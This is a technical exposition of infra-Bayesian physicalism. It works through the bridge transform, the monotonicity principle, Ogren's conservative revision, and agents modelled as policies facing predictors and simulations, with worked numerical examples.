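The proof shows that Br(Θ) and Br(Ξ∗Θ) allow the same distributions over y and α. If Ξ gives ordinary probabilities, filling in the physical states of a member of Br(Θ) by the rule uses only the physical state. This step can therefore be exchanged with the steps of the test procedure, and the result belongs to Br(Ξ∗Θ). Filling in detail does not affect y or α, so Br(Ξ∗Θ) allows every distribution over them that Br(Θ) allows. Conversely, by Proposition 2.10, coarsening any member of Br(Ξ∗Θ) gives a member of the transform of the coarsened belief, which is Br(Θ) because coarsening undoes the rule. Coarsening does not affect y or α either, so the two beliefs about them are equal.

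The result also holds if Ξ gives a set of distributions. Someone who knows nothing about how the thermometer responds to the casing gets the same bound on P as someone who knows its error rate.

We can compare the thermometer with a power supply that heats up with the same probabilities as the casing, but responds to P separately:

| What the physical state records | Overlap | P realized with probability at least |
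|---|---|---|
| thermometer reading only | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| casing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| casing and thermometer reading | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| casing and power supply | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| casing and memory voltage | 0 | 1 |

Once the casing is known, the thermometer gives no further information about P, because its reading is a trace of the casing. The power supply does give further information, because it is a second trace of P. Keeping only the thermometer reading loses some of the information in the casing, as Proposition 2.10 allows.

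### Why the transform never rules a program out

The bridge transform of a belief can never imply that a program is certainly not running. Suppose the coarse belief about the casing implied that P was certainly unrealized. The fine belief, which coarsens to exactly that belief, implies that P is certainly realized. By Proposition 2.10, the coarse transform must then contain members in which P is realized, which contradicts the supposition.

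We can do the same for any physicalist hypothesis by adding to each physical state a hidden memory that records the output of every program in R. Forgetting the memory gives back the original belief, so the transform of the original belief must allow for everything the transform of the detailed belief implies, including that every program is realized. The upper probability that a given program is realized is therefore always 1. The earlier construction that attaches {y} to each computational universe gives the same result, but this argument applies beyond Definition 1.1, to any definition that satisfies Proposition 2.10 and counts a perfect record of an output as realizing the program.

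Kosoy and Appel describe a direct tension between being able to say definitely that a program is not running and ensuring that closer study of the world's small-scale structure only narrows down the answer. They chose the second. Caution about ruling out a program seems reasonable if further detail might always turn up and might depend on programs that nobody has considered.

Even if an agent believes that its physical states are complete down to the last particle and that nothing in them varies with P, the transform still allows P to be realized, because a hypothesis cannot encode the claim that its description leaves nothing out. Ogren's revision gives up the general form of Proposition 2.10 so that programs can be ruled out.

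### Moving mass to smaller manifest sets

One-sidedness also has an exact form, which requires a way of comparing contributions that realize more or less. Let X be a partially ordered set, meaning that some pairs of its elements stand in a relation ≤ and others may be incomparable. For contributions θ and η on X, the stochastic order is defined by

θ ⪯ η if and only if θ(f) ≤ η(f) for every non-decreasing function f from X to the non-negative numbers.

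This order is standard in probability theory, and *Stochastic orders in stochastic networks* defines it the same way for random variables. For the bridge transform, X is elΓ×Φ, and (y, α, x) ≤ (y′, α′, x′) when the outputs are equal (y = y′), the physical states are equal (x = x′), and the first manifest set is contained in the second (α ⊆ α′). Triples with different outputs or physical states are therefore incomparable.

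For example, let η have mass 0.9 on (0, {0, 1}, warm) and 0.1 on (0, {0, 1}, cool). Let θ have mass 0.5 on (0, {0}, warm) and 0.4 on (0, {0, 1}, warm). Then θ ⪯ η, because moving 0.5 of the warm mass down to the manifest set {0} and removing the cool mass turns η into θ.

Two propositions show that the order always has this interpretation. By Proposition 2.2, θ ⪯ η holds exactly when we can move the mass of θ upwards, or leave it in place, so that the result is nowhere greater than η. By Proposition 2.3, it holds exactly when we can move the mass of η downwards so that the result is nowhere less than θ. Gabrielli and Minelli (2014) similarly describe stochastic dominance as being able to turn one measure into another by moving mass along the order, and prove an equivalence with flows on directed graphs.

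One direction is easy, since moving mass upwards can't lower the expectation of a non-decreasing function. For the other, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* gives a proof by Kosoy that treats mass as water in a network of pipes:

- A pipe of capacity θ(x) leads from a source to a first copy of each point x.
- A pipe of capacity η(x) leads from a second copy of each x to a drain.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity leads from the first copy of x to the second copy of x′ whenever x ≤ x′.

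The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the drain. Let A be the set of points whose supply pipes we leave intact, and let A↑ be the set of all points at or above some point of A. Water can reach every point of A↑, so we have to cut all the drain pipes from A↑, which have total capacity η(A↑). The function that is 1 on A↑ and 0 elsewhere is non-decreasing, so η(A↑) ≥ θ(A↑) ≥ θ(A). The supply pipes we cut have total capacity equal to the rest of θ. Every separation therefore removes capacity of at least the total mass of θ, so some flow carries all of θ to the drain. This flow gives the destination of each part of θ for Proposition 2.2, and reversing it gives Proposition 2.3.

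Proposition 2.4 states that Br(Θ) is closed downwards in this order: if θ belongs to Br(Θ) and η ⪯ θ, then η also belongs to Br(Θ). By Proposition 2.3, we can get η from θ by shrinking manifest sets, possibly by different amounts for different parts of the mass, and then removing some mass. When we apply the test procedure with any map s, mass at a triple whose manifest set shrank from α to α′ survives only if s(y) belongs to α′, and therefore to α. Shrinking the sets can therefore only cause more deletion. What the procedure leaves of η is no greater than what it leaves of θ. The latter belongs to Θ, so the former does too.

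### The monotonicity principle

Suppose an agent wants to prevent P from running, and loses 10 if P is realized and 0 if not. It can leave the computer alone or smash it before it starts. If it leaves the computer alone, P is certainly realized and the expected loss is 10. If it smashes the computer, P may be unrealized, but the transform still has a full-mass member in which P is realized. The agent evaluates its loss under the worst member, so the expected loss is still 10 and smashing the computer doesn't help. An agent with the opposite loss, 10 if P is unrealized and 0 if it is realized, would prefer to protect the computer, because its expected loss is 0 if the computer runs and 10 if the computer is smashed.

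Proposition 3.1 generalizes the first half of the example. Given a loss L(y, α), let Lmax(y, α) be the largest value of L(y, α′) over all subsets α′ of α that contain y. The two functions have the same expectation under every bridge transform. L never exceeds Lmax, so its expectation can't be larger. To show that the two are equal, we can take the worst member for Lmax and shrink each manifest set to the subset containing y where L is largest. The result is also a member by Proposition 2.4, and its expected L equals the original member's expected Lmax. For the agent that wants to prevent P, Lmax is 10 everywhere.

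So an agent behaves as if its loss were Lmax, which never rises when α shrinks. Kosoy and Appel therefore require all loss functions to have this property. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle, which means that, for given outputs, realizing more computations can never increase the loss.

Kosoy explained the principle to a reader using the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent may prefer either room to the other, but it must rank having neither experience worst and having both best. It therefore can't find the red room so unpleasant that it would rather have no experience at all.

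The principle implies that the destruction of the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a causally disconnected world never makes things worse overall, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, it implies that death is the worst outcome and that more copies of itself can never do harm. Most people can imagine a life worse than death or a world that should not exist, so the principle seems to exclude ordinary human preferences. About a year after publication, Kosoy called this apparent contradiction the "strongest objection to this formalism" and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also calls the requirement the theory's biggest limitation.

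Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses in 2021, roughly from the most to the least plausible in their view:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Describing human preferences might require a further theory, for instance about which of several copies a person should expect to be.
- The formalism is wrong. Building the transform only from its maximal members would avoid the principle, but it would break Propositions 2.9 and 2.10, and they expected this to harm learning.
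- An agent can never be certain what death is like, because every death is its first. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it can rank death above the worst possible outcome.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

The first and third responses explain why human preferences might appear to violate the principle, but neither lets a physicalist agent count a terrible world as worse than none. The third also makes the ranking of death depend on a belief about afterlives, but someone can prefer death to torture without holding any such belief.

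Kosoy and Appel thought the practical harm might be limited even if an AI system learned a user's loss function and made it monotone. The system would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than destruction, but something would already have gone badly wrong if only those options remained. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no incentive to do so. The exception they noted was a system looking for a compromise between users' preferences, which might make a separate world for each user and give no weight to things in Alice's world that are atrocities by Bob's standards. They did not claim to have found every way this could go wrong.

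In April 2023, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* traced the problem to worst-case reasoning. An infra-Bayesian agent that doesn't know what goes on inside quarks acts as if they were full of torture and contained no ice cream, so more torture changes nothing and any ice cream is an improvement. The essay suggests fixing this by counting every instance of an experience in full, so that new torture would add to whatever the quarks already contain. Infra-Bayesian physicalism would need reworking to allow this, because a manifest set records whether the world contains an output, not how many times. But the worst case includes torture inside quarks only if the agent's belief allows for it. The original transform always does, even when the agent has a detailed theory of quarks in which nothing depends on a program that involves torture.

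## Saying that a program is not running

Suppose a world has only one physical state, and we know only that a program P outputs either 0 or 1. Nothing in this world can vary with P's output, so the natural conclusion is that the world does not run P. The original transform doesn't allow this conclusion, because Br(⊤) contains every contribution that satisfies the support condition, including those in which P is realized.

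Under Ogren's revision, published in April 2025 as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this world certainly does not run P. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, which grew out of a short note she wrote. Kosoy describes the idea in that note as a postulate that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The new operation is called the conservative bridge transform, written CBr, and the original is called the liberal bridge transform.

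### Beliefs without physical states

The revision begins with the kind of belief a transform should produce. Ogren's Definition 3 calls an ultracontribution Θ on Γ×2^Γ a computationalist hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. Its members have mass only on pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, χ (s × id)∗ Θ ⊆ Θ.

By the second condition, Θ must be closed under changes to outputs, as the results of the liberal transform are.

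For example, if Θ contains mass 1 on (1, {0, 1}), the constant map to 0 shows that it also contains mass 1 on (0, {0, 1}). So a hypothesis can't assign certainty to an output that the world does not contain. Certainty is possible when the world does contain the output, because the same map deletes all the mass on (1, {1}) and so places no condition on Θ.

The condition also limits partial confidence: as with the primality test, the unrealized mass can't exceed the upper probability of either output.

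Kosoy reads the condition as two requirements on programs. If the output of a program P determines whether the world runs another program Q, the world must run P too. If P and Q are logically equivalent, the world must run both or neither.

Ogren's Proposition 4 makes the first requirement exact. Suppose a computer starts Q if and only if P outputs 1, so that Q is realized exactly when the true universe lies in the set A of universes where P outputs 1. Then every manifest set lies either entirely inside A or entirely outside it. If some α contained universes both inside and outside A, the second condition would let us pair α with either kind, and Q would have to be both realized and unrealized under the same α. A one-bit P is therefore realized. If P has more than two possible outputs, the world may contain only the information about whether the output is 1.

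Intersections, convex hulls and weighted mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses (Propositions 5 to 7). Ogren considers this weak evidence that the concept is natural. Kosoy notes that not all of these operations preserve the original theory's implicit requirement that the liberal transform leave a hypothesis unchanged.

For the world with one physical state, total uncertainty over the two pairs (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}) meets both conditions, because every map moves mass between these pairs and deletes nothing. Under this hypothesis, P is certainly not running. No liberal transform can produce this hypothesis, because a liberal transform always allows manifest sets with a single element.

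### Keeping the largest manifest sets

The conservative transform relies on the stochastic order from the previous section, which Ogren calls the information order. One contribution lies above another if we can reach it by enlarging manifest sets and adding mass. Definition 5 builds CBr(Θ) in four steps:

1. Keep only the maximal members of Br(Θ), those with no other member above them.
2. Apply every map s to each of them, delete the mass that leaves its manifest set, and add the results to the collection.
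3. Add all mixtures and limits of what we now have, which gives the closed convex hull.
4. Add every contribution that is smaller in the ordinary sense, with no more mass at any triple.

The first step removes the members that realize more than necessary. The second step is needed because the maximal members alone may not meet the second condition on computationalist hypotheses. Changing outputs may delete mass, and the result may no longer be maximal. By Proposition 2, forgetting the physical state in CBr(Θ) always leaves a computationalist hypothesis. The last two steps turn the collection into an ultracontribution.

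The fourth step removes mass but never shrinks a manifest set. If it also shrank manifest sets, the result would be Br(Θ) again, because every member of Br(Θ) lies below some maximal member in the information order.

In the world with one physical state, we can always move mass from (0, {0}) up to (0, {0, 1}), and from (1, {1}) up to (1, {0, 1}). The maximal members therefore have mass 1, divided between (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). The other steps add contributions only on these two pairs, so the upper probability that P is realized is now 0.

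Despite the difference in this example, any non-negative loss that obeys the monotonicity principle has the same expectation under both transforms. Ogren does not state this, but it follows from two facts. CBr(Θ) is a subset of Br(Θ), since Br(Θ) is already closed under steps 2 to 4, and every member of Br(Θ) lies below some maximal member, which CBr(Θ) contains. The lower probability that a program is realized is therefore the same under both, so a program that is certainly realized under Br(Θ) is also certainly realized under CBr(Θ).

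The results differ for agents that want a program not to run. Under the liberal transform, the agent that loses 10 if P is realized gained nothing by smashing its computer. Under the conservative transform, smashing the computer reduces its expected loss from 10 to 0 if the agent believes that nothing in the world will vary with P afterward.

The agent still needs Knightian uncertainty about the output. If it treats the output as a fair coin toss, every full-mass member of Br(Θ) realizes P, even in the world with one physical state. Every member of CBr(Θ) is then also in Br(Θ).

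### The noisy lamp again

The noisy lamp is dark with probability 0.8 if the program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. Under the liberal transform, the unrealized share of a full-mass member could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Ogren does not work out a case like this, but we can calculate the conservative result from Definition 5.

Suppose a full-mass member of Br(Θ) gives output 0 mass a and output 1 mass 1 − a. By the identity map, output 0 must have 0.8a on dark and 0.2a on lit, and output 1 must have 0.3(1 − a) on dark and 0.7(1 − a) on lit. The constant map to 1 moves the unrealized mass of output 0 to output 1, which can take only another 0.3a on dark and 0.7a on lit. The unrealized mass of output 0 is therefore at most 0.3a on dark. On lit it is at most 0.2a, because output 0 has no more mass there. Output 0 thus has at most 0.5a of unrealized mass. By the same argument,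 output 1 has at most 0.5(1 − a), so the total is at most 0.5.

The contribution that reaches all these limits passes every test, and every other full-mass member with the same a lies below it. The maximal full-mass members therefore have exactly 0.5 of unrealized mass. The later steps don't change this, because a map s either leaves such a member unchanged or deletes some of its mass, and mixing full-mass members keeps the unrealized mass at 0.5. Every full-mass member of CBr(Θ) therefore has exactly 0.5 of unrealized mass.

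The conservative transform therefore keeps only the answer that fits a lamp ignoring the program half the time. It drops the answer that fits a lamp garbling the output, even though the agent has learned nothing more about the lamp.

The upper probability that the program is realized is nevertheless not 0.5, because some maximal members have less than full mass. One of them is this:

| Output, manifest set, lamp | Mass |
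|---|---|
| (0, {0}, dark) | 4/7, about 0.571 |
| (1, {0, 1}, dark) | 3/35, about 0.086 |
| (1, {0, 1}, lit) | 1/5 |

The total is 6/7. The missing 1/7 belongs on a lit lamp with output 0, but the constant map to 0 already moves 0.2 there, which is all the hypothesis allows. We also can't enlarge the manifest set {0}. The swap map needs a weight of 1 on output 0 to cover the 0.2 it moves to a lit lamp, so no weight remains for any unrealized mass it would move the other way.

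No member of CBr(Θ) has more realized mass than this one, so an agent that loses 1 if the program runs has an expected loss of about 0.571, compared with 1 under the liberal transform. An agent that loses 1 if the program does not run has an expected loss of 0.5 under both transforms. The lower and upper probabilities that the program is realized, 0.5 and about 0.571, differ slightly because the lamp's error rates are unequal. If both error rates were 0.3, the lower and upper probabilities would both be 0.4.

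### Applying the transform twice

Suppose we apply a transform, forget the physical states, and then treat the manifest sets themselves as physical states. A manifest set represents everything the world contains about the programs, so a second application should not find anything new. For the liberal transform, Proposition 2.8 of the 2021 article confirms this:

Br(pr Br(Θ)) = [(id × diag)∗ pr Br(Θ)]↓.

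Here pr drops the physical state, diag copies the manifest set into the physical state's place, and the arrow adds everything lower in the information order. Dropping the copy gives back the result of the first application, pr Br(Θ). An operation is called idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.

Ogren's Proposition 3 is the counterpart for the conservative transform. For any computationalist hypothesis Θ,

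pr CBr(Θ) = Θ,

where the old manifest set, which we write β, serves as the physical state and pr forgets it. The new manifest set α can't contain anything outside β, because Θ never pairs β with a universe outside it. Enlarging α to β always gives another member of Br(Θ), because the test procedure then demands exactly what the second condition on computationalist hypotheses guarantees. In the maximal members, therefore, α equals β, and forgetting one of two identical copies loses nothing.

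If the hypothesis is that P is not running, its only manifest set is {0, 1}. After the replacement, there is one physical state and total uncertainty about the output, which is the case we started with. The conservative transform gives {0, 1} again, whereas the liberal transform would add {0} and {1} and lose the belief that P is not running.

By Corollary 1, every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some belief about outputs and physics. We prove this by applying Proposition 3 with 2^Γ as the set of physical states. Corollary 1 and Proposition 2 together imply that Definitions 3 and 5 describe the same class of beliefs.

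### Whether physical states are needed

A reader of the 2021 article asked Kosoy what Φ contributes, given that the theory discards the physical state before evaluating any loss. She replied that Φ matters for the prior, the agent's initial weighting of hypotheses. An agent should favour hypotheses that are simple as descriptions of physics, and the transform carries this preference over to beliefs about programs. But she then noticed that, because of Proposition 2.8, directly favouring simple beliefs on Γ×2^Γ might work about as well, provided that the transform leaves them unchanged. The theory could then drop Φ but would still need the bridge transform.

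Definition 3 goes further and mentions neither. Φ is still useful for constructing hypotheses, because a physical theory concerns particles or fields, and it is much easier to state how these depend on programs and then apply CBr than to write down a belief about manifest sets by hand. Kosoy left open whether the right prior will need Φ.

She later sketched a prior without it. Each hypothesis is a machine that can look up the output of any program in two computational universes, the true one and a candidate, and must decide whether the candidate belongs to the manifest set. It may exclude the candidate only if it has found a program whose outputs differ between the two universes. The true universe can't differ from itself, so it always belongs to its own manifest set. In this version, a law of physics would be simple if a short program could decide which outputs to compare.

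### Ignorance treated as absence

The conservative transform can rule programs out, but Proposition 2.9 does not hold for it, so sharpening a belief does not always sharpen its transform. Ogren's counterexample is again a world with one physical state. Under total uncertainty, the only manifest set is {0, 1}. If the agent then becomes certain that P outputs 1, the only manifest set is {1}, which the earlier result excluded. The agent has gone from being certain that P is not running to being certain that it is, just by learning the output.

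The change is gradual if the agent learns gradually. If the agent believes that output 0 has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, every full-mass member of the conservative transform has an unrealized share of exactly 0.3, the width of the interval, while the liberal transform allows any share up to 0.3. Neither answer has much to do with physics in a world without a trace of anything, but the conservative one is more definite.

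One could defend the jump in Ogren's example with Kosoy and Appel's reply about objectivity, which is that an agent's memory makes what it has learned part of the world. The world in the example has no room for a memory, and a hypothesis that included one would have more physical states.

This defence does not work when the agent learns about physics instead. Suppose the agent is totally uncertain about P, a lamp, and how they are related. Every output is then possible with every state of the lamp, so under the conservative transform P is certainly not running. If the agent later learns that the lamp has reliably shown P's output all along, the result changes to P certainly running. The first answer was a mistake caused by ignorance. Ogren acknowledges that the liberal transform of total uncertainty allows every combination of computation and physics, whereas the conservative one amounts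 to a confident claim that the two are unconnected.

The mistake can affect decisions. Suppose an agent has to switch on one of two machines and loses 10 if P runs. It knows that the first machine's lamp is lit with probability 0.45 if P outputs 0 and 0.55 if P outputs 1, and it knows nothing about the second machine. Under the conservative transform, the expected loss is 1 for the first machine and 0 for the second, so the agent chooses the machine it knows nothing about. Under the liberal transform, both have an expected loss of 10, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

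The agent could avoid this by assigning probabilities to several definite hypotheses. If it gives probability 0.3 to the second machine's lamp reliably showing P's output and 0.7 to the lamp ignoring P, and averages after the transform, the expected loss is 3. But the agent then has to assign a probability to something it knows nothing about, and infra-Bayesianism exists partly to make that unnecessary.

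Kosoy and Appel warned in 2021 about nearly the same construction, but without the step that applies the maps s. Ogren's counterexample confirms their warning for Proposition 2.9. The computer with the warm casing confirms it for Proposition 2.10, because its coarse description now implies that P is not running, while its fine description implies that P is running.

Nobody seems to have settled whether the construction also harms learning, as they expected. Ogren mentions the loss of Proposition 2.9 only in a footnote and does not discuss its effect on learning, though he describes the missing learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. He calls for regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

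Kosoy partly concedes the point, but she still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not. In her view, this limits the guarantees we can hope for. The revised theory lets an agent prefer that a program not run, and lets a hypothesis imply that it does not, but the agent can't confirm by observation that the program isn't running.

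Her later sketch of a learning theory may avoid part of the difficulty. In it, the agent learns about mathematics by running computations, but its belief about which facts the physical world contains is a fixed prior. The agent therefore never has to learn from experience that a program is not running. The sketch defines successful learning but does not prove that any agent achieves it.

### Looking for axioms

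Ogren hopes that a list of properties that only one transform satisfies could lead to a better definition, or give us more confidence in one of the existing two. No such result seems to have appeared since.

Given the hidden-memory argument, any such list has to choose between Proposition 2.10 and the ability to rule programs out.

For the liberal transform, it follows quickly from Definition 1.1 that Br(Θ) is the largest set of contributions on elΓ×Φ that is closed under changes to outputs and whose members all belong to Θ once we forget the manifest set. If θ belongs to any set with these two properties, so does the result of applying any map s to θ and deleting what leaves its manifest set. Forgetting the manifest set then gives a member of Θ, so θ satisfies the map condition.

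CBr(Θ) also has both properties, but the liberal transform is the largest set that does, so it excludes nothing without a reason. To single out the conservative transform, we would need an axiom for Kosoy's opposite default, that no program runs without a reason. Asking for the smallest set instead would not work, because attaching the manifest set {y} to every universe y gives a set that has both properties and gives back all of Θ, but under which every program runs. Both transforms also rely on closure under every map from Γ to Γ, so a list of axioms would have to justify the maps that Szűcs doubted, which make one program's new output depend on another's old one.

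## An agent whose decisions are the programs

Kosoy and Appel intended an agent to find itself in a world, so the programs in R have to include the agent. An agent's source code is a program that takes the history of past actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. Running the code on each possible history gives a separate program. If R contains only these programs, a computational universe assigns an action to every possible history, which makes it a policy, and Γ is the set of all policies. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the same Γ.

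Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts it will see a red room. The agent applies the informal test to its own code with the red room as input. If the physical world would depend on which hand the code then decides to raise, the hypothesis predicts that the agent sees a red room.

### Thirty-two policies and eight sequences

Suppose an agent acts, sees one observation and acts again. Its actions are a and b, and the observation is 0 or 1. It may have to respond to five histories: the empty history at the start, a0, a1, b0 and b1. A policy chooses one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2^5 = 32 policies. We take the eight possible sequences of action, observation and second action as the physical states.

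Suppose also that the agent sees 0 with probability 0.8 after a and with probability 0.3 after b. The hypothesis Θ combines these probabilities with total uncertainty about the policy. If the sequence is (a, 0, b), it contains the following facts about the agent's code:

| History | Response | Realized under the largest manifest set |
|---|---|---|
| empty | a | yes |
| a0 | b | yes |
| a1 | a or b | no |
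| b0 | a or b | no |
| b1 | a or b | no |

The sequence leaves three responses open, so 2^3 = 8 policies agree with it, and these form the largest manifest set. The two realized responses are to the empty history and to a0, which are exactly the inputs the agent received. The transform finds these inputs from how the sequences depend on the policy, even though the hypothesis doesn't state where the agent is or what it sees.

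### When the largest set is always allowed

Checking the map condition directly for 32 policies would involve 32^32 maps, a 49-digit number. Proposition 4.1 gives the answer without this check for a class of hypotheses that includes every ordinary environment.

The proposition uses a relation Q that pairs each policy with the sequences it is consistent with. A policy y is consistent with a sequence x if y chooses the action recorded in x at every step. In the example, each policy is consistent with two sequences, one for each observation, and each sequence is consistent with eight policies. We write Q⁻¹(x) for the set of policies consistent with x.

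The proposition also requires the probabilities to have a particular form. There must be a single measure ϖ on the sequences such that a policy y gives each sequence x the mass ϖ(x) if the two are consistent, and no mass otherwise. The example has this form:

| Sequences | ϖ of each |
|---|---|
| (a, 0, a) and (a, 0, b) | 0.8 |
| (a, 1, a) and (a, 1, b) | 0.2 |
| (b, 0, a) and (b, 0, b) | 0.3 |
| (b, 1, a) and (b, 1, b) | 0.7 |

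The total mass of ϖ is 4, so it is not a probability distribution, but the two sequences consistent with any one policy have a total mass of 1. The policy determines which sequences are possible without changing their masses. Kosoy and Appel call this a polycontribution kernel and point out that an environment in the usual sense is exactly such a kernel. The proposition also covers a set of such kernels, together with their mixtures and limits, so the agent may know only that 0 follows a with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

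If Ξ is a kernel of this kind, or a set of them, Proposition 4.1 states that

Br(⊤⋉Ξ) = [⊤⋉(Q⁻¹⋊Ξ)]↓.

To construct the right side, we take any mixture of policies, let Ξ generate the sequences, and attach to each sequence x the manifest set Q⁻¹(x). The arrow then adds everything lower in the information order. The manifest sets are as large as the support bound of Proposition 2.7 allows.

To prove this for a single environment, we start with one policy y and put mass ϖ(x) on (y, Q⁻¹(x), x) for each sequence x consistent with y. The support condition holds because y belongs to Q⁻¹(x) for each such x. Suppose a map s sends y to another policy y′. The procedure deletes the mass at x unless y′ is also consistent with x, which leaves ϖ(x) on (y′, x) for every x consistent with both policies. The hypothesis allows ϖ(x) on (y′, x) for every x consistent with y′, so the result is in Θ and the original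 contribution is in the transform.

For example, suppose y chooses a at the start and b after either observation, and y′ differs only in choosing a after a1. Moving y to y′ leaves 0.8 on (a, 0, b) and deletes the 0.2 on (a, 1, b). The hypothesis allows y′ to have the same 0.8 on (a, 0, b) and another 0.2 on (a, 1, a).

The transform is convex, so it also contains all mixtures of such contributions, and by Proposition 2.4 it contains everything below them. Conversely, forgetting the manifest sets in any member of the transform gives a member of Θ, and no manifest set at x can be larger than Q⁻¹(x), so every member lies below a contribution of the kind we constructed.

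All the policies in Q⁻¹(x) give the physical state x the same probability, unlike the two outputs behind the noisy lamp. Chance determines which inputs the agent's code receives, but it does not garble the code's outputs. The formula for noisy traces is consistent with this. If we know that the agent starts with a, and know every other response except the one to a1, two policies remain. Their distributions overlap by 0.8, so the response to a1 is realized with probability at least 0.2, which is the probability that the agent sees 1.

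As usual, the liberal transform allows the world to also run the code on histories that don't occur. The conservative transform rules this out here, because every member of Br(Θ) lies below one with the largest sets, and the transform keeps only those sets.

Kosoy and Appel also prove that a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, has the same expected loss for each policy as in the usual account, where a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment.

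Proposition 4.4 extends the analysis to an agent with access to a computer, so Γ also covers the outputs z of programs other than the agent. It assumes that these outputs are not entangled with the agent's policy. The transform then lies between two bounds. The lower bound attaches {z} × Q⁻¹(x) to each sequence, so all the other programs are realized. The upper bound attaches every possible z together with Q⁻¹(x), so none of the other programs has to be realized. Both bounds include everything lower in the information order. Adding a one-bit program P gives 64 computational universes, and the two bounds give manifest sets of 8 and 16 for any sequence. If action a runs P and displays its output as the observation, the largest set for (a, 0, b) has 8 elements. If action b does not run P and the agent knows nothing about P's output, the largest set for (b, 0, b) has 16. The two bounds agree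 about the agent's own responses, so a selfish agent's losses again match the usual account.

### A predictor that runs the agent

The assumption behind Proposition 4.4 fails if the computer can run the agent's own code. Kosoy and Appel write that an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulations. The same is true if someone else simulates the agent.

Suppose a predictor runs the agent's code on the history a1, whatever the agent sees, and stores the response. A physical state now consists of a sequence and the stored response. Let the sequence be (a, 0, b) and the stored response a. A policy that agrees with this state has to choose a at the start, b after a0 and a after a1, so the response to a1 is realized even though the agent never saw a 1. Only the responses to b0 and b1 are still open, which shrinks the largest manifest set from 8 policies to 4.

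The predictor does not change the probability of any sequence of actions and observations. In the usual account, a hypothesis covers only these sequences, so the worlds with and without the predictor are identical.

If the agent sees a 1, the stored response only repeats the last action of the sequence, and the largest manifest set still has 8 policies. A second run on the same history doesn't change that number. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking when two copies of an AI system become one. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but we could move them into the same room, or replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She sees no clear point along the way where the number of copies changes.

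Filan also raised the case of someone who reasons about a program without executing it. Definition 1.1 does not distinguish this from execution, because it depends only on whether the physical world varies with the program's output. Suppose that after choosing a, the agent sees 0 if a predictor expects it to respond to a1 with a, and 1 if the predictor expects b. The prediction is right nine times in ten, however the predictor arrives at it. If we know that the agent starts with a and responds to a0 with b, the two possible responses to a1 share only the sequence (a, 0, b), which has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The overlap is 0.1, so the response to a1 is realized with probability at least 0.9. The probability of seeing 0 depends on what the agent would have done after seeing 1, so this setup is not an environment in the usual sense.

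### Experiences that do not occur

A simulation can change what a selfish agent should do. In the usual account, the agent's loss depends on the one history that occurs. Kosoy and Appel instead define a selfish agent's loss as the lowest loss among all the histories it experiences, including simulated ones. If a history breaks off early, its loss is that of its worst possible continuation.

Suppose the agent loses 10 if it sees 0 and 2 if it sees 1. With the predictor that stores the response to a1, the expected losses are as follows:

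| First action | Without the predictor | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8.4 | 2 |
| b | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Without the predictor, the agent should choose b, which makes seeing a 1 more likely. With the predictor, it should choose a. It will then probably see a 0, but the predictor also runs the agent's code on a1, and the agent counts that run as its own, better experience.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their account differs from the usual one when someone simulates a selfish agent in a situation that does not arise. They call this an "artifact" and expect that a suitable loss function could avoid it for unselfish agents, for instance by counting only copies outside simulations. They also suggest that the problem may disappear if the predictor shuts down its simulations. The rule assumes the worst continuation for a life that breaks off, so a simulation that stops early will usually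 not be the best-off copy. Shutting down the simulation does not help in the two-step example, where the simulated response already completes the sequence.

"Artifact" is an odd word here, because the theory itself treats a simulated experience as being as real as any other, and anyone who accepts that view should expect simulations to matter. Letting the best experience alone determine the loss is more doubtful, and Kosoy and Appel call that definition "somewhat arbitrary". The bridge transform implies only that the response to a1 is realized.

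The predictor still runs the code on a1, but this does not help an agent that chooses b, because that history contains a false memory of having chosen a. Kosoy and Appel exclude such histories from the agent's experiences and ignore what its code does on them when evaluating a policy. A history counts only if the world also runs the code on every earlier part of it and the code's outputs match the remembered actions. Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent held responsible for copies with invented memories could not trust its own memory, and so could never learn anything with certainty. She requires logical rather than physical continuity, so general anaesthesia does not interrupt it, provided that the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped.

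This exclusion can leave the agent worse off when a predictor's decision depends on what the agent would do in the excluded histories. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with a small sum of money. A predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it expected the agent to take the box alone. Kosoy describes a variant in which the agent first presses button A or button B, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take the box alone whichever button it pressed. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which chooses the best policy for all histories together, takes the box alone and finds it full. A physicalist agent that presses A regards the version of itself that pressed B as "not really me", so it can't rely on what that version would do. In the worst case, that version takes both the box and the small sum, and the box is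 empty whatever the agent does after pressing A. The agent may therefore take both as well.

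## A quantum measurement

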